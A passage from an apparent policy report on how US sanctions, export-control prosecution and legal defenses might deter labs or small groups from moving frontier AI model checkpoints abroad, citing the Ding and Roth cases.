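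The United States can also impose sanctions, as it did in October 2026 on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Sanctions can cut a foreign company off from American banks and suppliers without a trial, which could worry a cluster's owner more than indicting the engineers would.

### Defenses based on the order's validity

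A laboratory that received a letter would know about the license requirement, so its best defense might be that Commerce had no power to impose it. A judge in a criminal case would then consider the objections to the June letter, such as its use of a rule on military intelligence to cover the whole world.

Ignoring the letter and raising this defense later would be very risky. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Supreme Court held that someone who knows of a legal duty and considers it invalid can still violate it willfully. A lawyer's opinion that the letter does not cover a certain transfer would help more than an opinion that the letter is void, because it can support a good-faith belief that the transfer is lawful. An opinion that the letter is void shows that the laboratory understood the order and chose to disobey it.

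Defendants can also argue that the technology was already public. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), a case about technical data bound for China, the government had to prove that the documents were not in the public domain, and it did. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also rejected a free-speech defense. The public-domain defense would fail for a secret checkpoint, but it might succeed for a training recipe assembled mostly from published papers.

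### Large companies and small groups

The threat of prosecution should strongly deter a large laboratory's executives. They have careers, homes and shares in the United States, and a possible prison sentence matters more to them than a $1 million fine. They would also depend on many other people to keep the transfer secret. Anyone who learns of an export violation can report it to BIS. A company that reports its own violation can expect a lower penalty, so if its lawyers discover that a director has sent a checkpoint to Norway, it has a good reason to report the director.

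A small group has fewer people who might reveal the move, and a denial order means little to members who already plan to live abroad. The threat of charges or sanctions may be more likely to deter the owner of the cluster they rent, if the owner knows where the checkpoint came from.

The sentences imposed so far are unlikely to deter such a group. Ding received less than a year for stealing technology from one of the world's largest AI developers. A judge might punish the theft of a frontier model much more heavily, though.

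Prosecution is also slow compared with training. Two years passed between Roth's trip to China and his indictment. Prosecutors dated Ding's first thefts to 2022 and charged him in March 2024. A group that took a checkpoint abroad and needed three more months of training could finish the model long before a grand jury heard the case.
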